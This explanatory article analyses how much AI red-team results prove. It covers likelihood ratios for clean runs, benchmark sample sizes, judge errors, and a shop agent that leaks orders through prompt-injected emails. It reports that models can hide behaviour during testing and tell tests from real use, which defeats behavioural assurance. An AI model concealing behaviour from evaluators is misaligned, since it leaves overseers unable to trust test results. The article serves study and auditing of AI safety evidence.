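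Here p_u is the harm rate of an unsafe system, p_s is the harm rate of an acceptably safe one, and n is the number of independent attempts. If Λ is 1, both kinds of system are equally likely to produce a clean result, so a clean result is not evidence for either. The closer Λ is to 0, the more strongly a clean result suggests that the system is acceptably safe rather than unsafe.

Kaur's main example is a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or half that, Λ is 0.77. Somebody who thought the two equally likely beforehand would lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 44%, which is hardly any change. The same clean run is much more informative about a more common harm:

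| Clean attempts | Harm rates compared | Λ | Chance of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (the shop) | 1% and 0.5% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 200 (the shop) | 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.90 | 48% |
| 520 | 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 520 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |

How small Λ should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times worse than a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a Λ of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean attempts when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The shop could reasonably accept a higher Λ when testing for leaked orders than a developer should when testing for help with biological weapons.

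Testing with stock prompts becomes impractical for very rare harms. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one category. If the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, even a clean run of that size would not halve the odds that the risk is elevated. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category is that rare, since nobody has good measurements. If one is that rare, the developer would need other evidence.

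One failure in 520 attempts could show that a system breaches a requirement that a harm never happen, and also support the claim that it meets a requirement that the harm happen less than 1% of the time. If the testers can reproduce the failure, it proves that the system is capable of the harm, which no number of clean attempts can disprove. But a system with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts, and one with a 0.5% rate about three times, so a single failure favours the lower rate.

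### Why an attack that beats everything proves little

Kaur extends the formula from fixed sets of prompts to any way of attacking a system, including skilled people who adapt as they go. The harm rates become q₁, the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. How much a result can prove depends on the gap between them.

Suppose an expert campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If it fails against a new system, the likelihood ratio Λ (the chance of failure against an unsafe system divided by the chance against a safe one) is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, so the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A passive set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean attempts to provide equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is 0.1%. If a campaign instead breaks both kinds of system 90% of the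 time, Λ is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, and neither failure nor success helps testers tell which kind they faced.

A high attack success rate doesn't show that a test can tell good systems from bad ones. Dreadnode's 85% attack success rate for Llama 4 Scout comes from a case study with a single target, so a reader can't tell whether a much safer model would have scored 20% or 80%.

To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know to have the weakness. The shop already has one, because the same attack produced 12 leaks before the filter was added. If that first test had found no leaks, an auditor could not have known whether the agent was safe or the emails were badly written. Measuring q₀ is harder, since it requires a system that everybody agrees is safe. The shop could send the emails to a copy of the agent whose database account can't read other customers' orders. If the scoring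 software still reported leaks of those orders, the reports would probably be errors.

According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against those models. The 90% and 10% rates are illustrations, not measurements from a real campaign, so an auditor shouldn't use them as defaults.

Adaptive testing also changes what counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, so n is 1. A new trial would require a different tester or a new start with no shared information. Kaur thinks counting these prompts as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour.

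Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and a security firm has an interest in the conclusion that skilled attacks can provide more evidence than a large collection of stock prompts. That interest doesn't affect the formulas, which anyone can check with a calculator. The harm rates are more open to dispute because Kaur had to assume them.

### Eight test suites against the same standard

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. The calculations differ between suites only in the number of prompts, so the audit shows whether each suite is large enough but doesn't assess the prompts themselves. The table lists four of the suites. Power is the chance of detecting a real drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% when comparing two models.

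| Suite | Prompts | Power | Chance of missing a 1% harm rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | Almost 0 | 12% |

None of the eight suites has 80% power, the usual target, to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, which would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer who uses one of them to test for such an improvement will often miss a real one or report noise as one. The suites are better at showing that a single model's harm rate is low. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to show a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.1%.

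The suites at the two ends of the range are odd choices for this purpose because XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this but includes them because people cite them to support the same kind of claim. The audit is more useful as a guide to sample sizes than as a ranking.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts are about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This difference matters more for a requirement about everyday use than for one about attackers, because the queries came mostly from ordinary users and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks.

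### Comparing one success rate with another

Auditors often have two rates to compare, such as this year's and last year's, or those of two suppliers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Both rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). All the authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in how people compare AI systems, but they reran some of the experiments they criticise.

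Their example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and had a scoring model pick the best one. For the second, they used a single response. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two scores therefore measure different things.

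In one study, researchers sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more varied, and counted it as successful if any response was harmful. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model, though the two studies used different judges.

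The same ambiguity could cause a dispute about the shop's agent. The agent leaks in 6% of single attempts, but if the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of leaking at least once in 50. If a contract required "an attack success rate below 10%" without specifying the number of attempts, the shop could claim it had complied and the customer could claim it had not.

Measurement validity depends heavily on the judge, the person or software that decides whether an attack succeeded. The expected rate is:

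measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

In the paper's example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. An auditor who knew only that the judge was "80% accurate" would prefer one supplier over the other, even though their true rates are equal.

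False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. If the shop's judge caught every leak but also flagged 2% of harmless replies, a measured rate of 6% would mean a true rate of about 4%. Missed leaks matter more in the retest. If the judge caught only 80% of them, the upper limit after the fix would rise from 1.5% to about 1.9%. A person can read all of the shop's 400 replies in an afternoon, which is safer than correcting for the judge's errors.

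Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. The paper cites a study in which a rule-based judge scored the same attack at 24% on one Claude model and 40% on another, while a ChatGPT-based judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

The test prompts can be invalid too. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the 10 prompts in its political activities category, only 1 was judged to clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, while 7 were judged borderline and 2 plainly acceptable. A model that answered all 10 would have a 100% failure rate in that category, and an auditor who mapped that result to a requirement on harmful content would count legitimate answers as failures.

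Red-team results also depend on how the testers' instructions are worded. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* kept the attacking model and method fixed, varied the instructions in 45 ways, and collected 20,812 usable responses from five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The paper concludes that results obtained with different instructions are not comparable. These success rates are tentative because the examples and definitions came with the five original templates, and other differences between the templates may explain part of the effect. A single model also judged all the responses. Still, a shop that adds examples to its testers' instructions between a spring test and an autumn one should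 expect more leaks in autumn, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that research has called into question whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. It says the outcome can change significantly with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had little access or few resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more positive about red teaming's record of finding vulnerabilities, but adds that teams sometimes miss them and that multi-agent systems are especially hard to test.

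These doubts apply to rates, comparisons and clean results, which are the results a company most wants to map to a requirement. They don't make an individual finding less reliable. If the shop's testers can show the email and the leaked order, the leak happened, regardless of what another team would have found.

### Claims that testing behaviour can't settle

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly ask for assurances where this assumption may not hold, such as the absence of hidden objectives or of behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. A model that hides a behaviour during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. In Kaur's terms, q₁ and q₀ are both zero, so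 Λ is exactly 1 whether there are 200 attempts or 2 million. There is some evidence for this concern, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. A fragile claim may still be true. "Our agent resists prompt injection" would be fragile if the shop's only evidence were the clean retest, which covered one route of attack.

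Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" for cases where the evidence a rule accepts requires more access than independent testers can normally get. Some evidence comes from talking to a model, some from reading documents about it, and some from inspecting its internal workings. They rated 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and companies' voluntary frameworks. Green means testers have enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means the necessary access isn't available at scale. Three of their ratings are in the table. The evidence listed for SB 53 and AI Verify follows their description, and the evidence for Article 55 comes from the Act itself.

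| Instrument | Evidence it asks for | Access that evidence presumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation with documented adversarial testing | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own report on how it assessed catastrophic risks, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Results from a testing toolkit and answers to a governance questionnaire | Behaviour | Green/amber |

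AI Verify does best because most of its requirements are measurable. A company runs tests, such as checking robustness to specified inputs or comparing bias with a documented threshold, and an outsider can repeat them. The half rated amber covers hidden objectives and deception, which the toolkit doesn't measure.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims of this kind. They also say such tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, since one success proves it. Most of the shop's requirements are bounded. For example, 299 attempts without a leak can support the claim that fewer than 1% of emails with a hidden instruction cause a leak, but only for the kind of email tested.

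However, their ratings don't consistently follow their own rule, which compares the access that the evidence presumes with the access testers have. They apply one standard of tester access to every row, so Article 55 and SB 53, which presume the same access, should get the same colour, but one is amber and the other red. Eight instruments that presume only behavioural access are rated amber, but the rule would make them green because testers routinely have that access.

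Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 red because, they reason, nobody can verify from a model's behaviour and documents that it poses no catastrophic risks. The rating therefore seems to be based on the access needed to verify the safety claim, which differs from the access that the accepted evidence presumes. Rating the claims is probably the better method, but Article 55 also covers severe risks, so there would then be a good case for rating it red too.

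It is also debatable whether SB 53 requires a developer to prove that a risk is absent. The law requires the developer to report how it assessed the risk, which doesn't necessarily require that proof. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply while the gap remains, and that regulators may have chosen to check processes because nobody can verify outcomes completely. For an auditor, a red-team report can be good evidence that a developer carried out the assessment it reported under SB 53, but poor evidence that the model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.

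The inventory also has some smaller problems. Their discussion mentions four red rows, but it counts SB 1047 twice, and the governor of California vetoed that bill. They acknowledge that they checked only 4 of the 21 rows against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The inventory is a useful prompt to ask what access a rule needs, but the colours aren't reliable enough to cite as findings about particular laws. The argument about models that hide behaviour is much stronger and doesn't depend on the colours.

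Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model to the voluntary access that developers already give outside evaluators. One example is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, for instance, whether it is being deceptive. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 10 of every 11 flagged responses would be honest. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap, and they expect them to work in the near term only on models much smaller than the largest ones.

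The shop can more easily show that it meets its own absolute requirement, that the agent must never disclose an order to anyone except the buyer. No number of test emails without a disclosure can prove this, but the auditor doesn't need to look inside the model either. If the agent's database account can read only the sender's orders, the auditor can inspect the permission, check who can change it and try some forbidden queries. The auditor would still have to look for other ways an order could reach the agent, such as a forwarded email or memory kept between customers.
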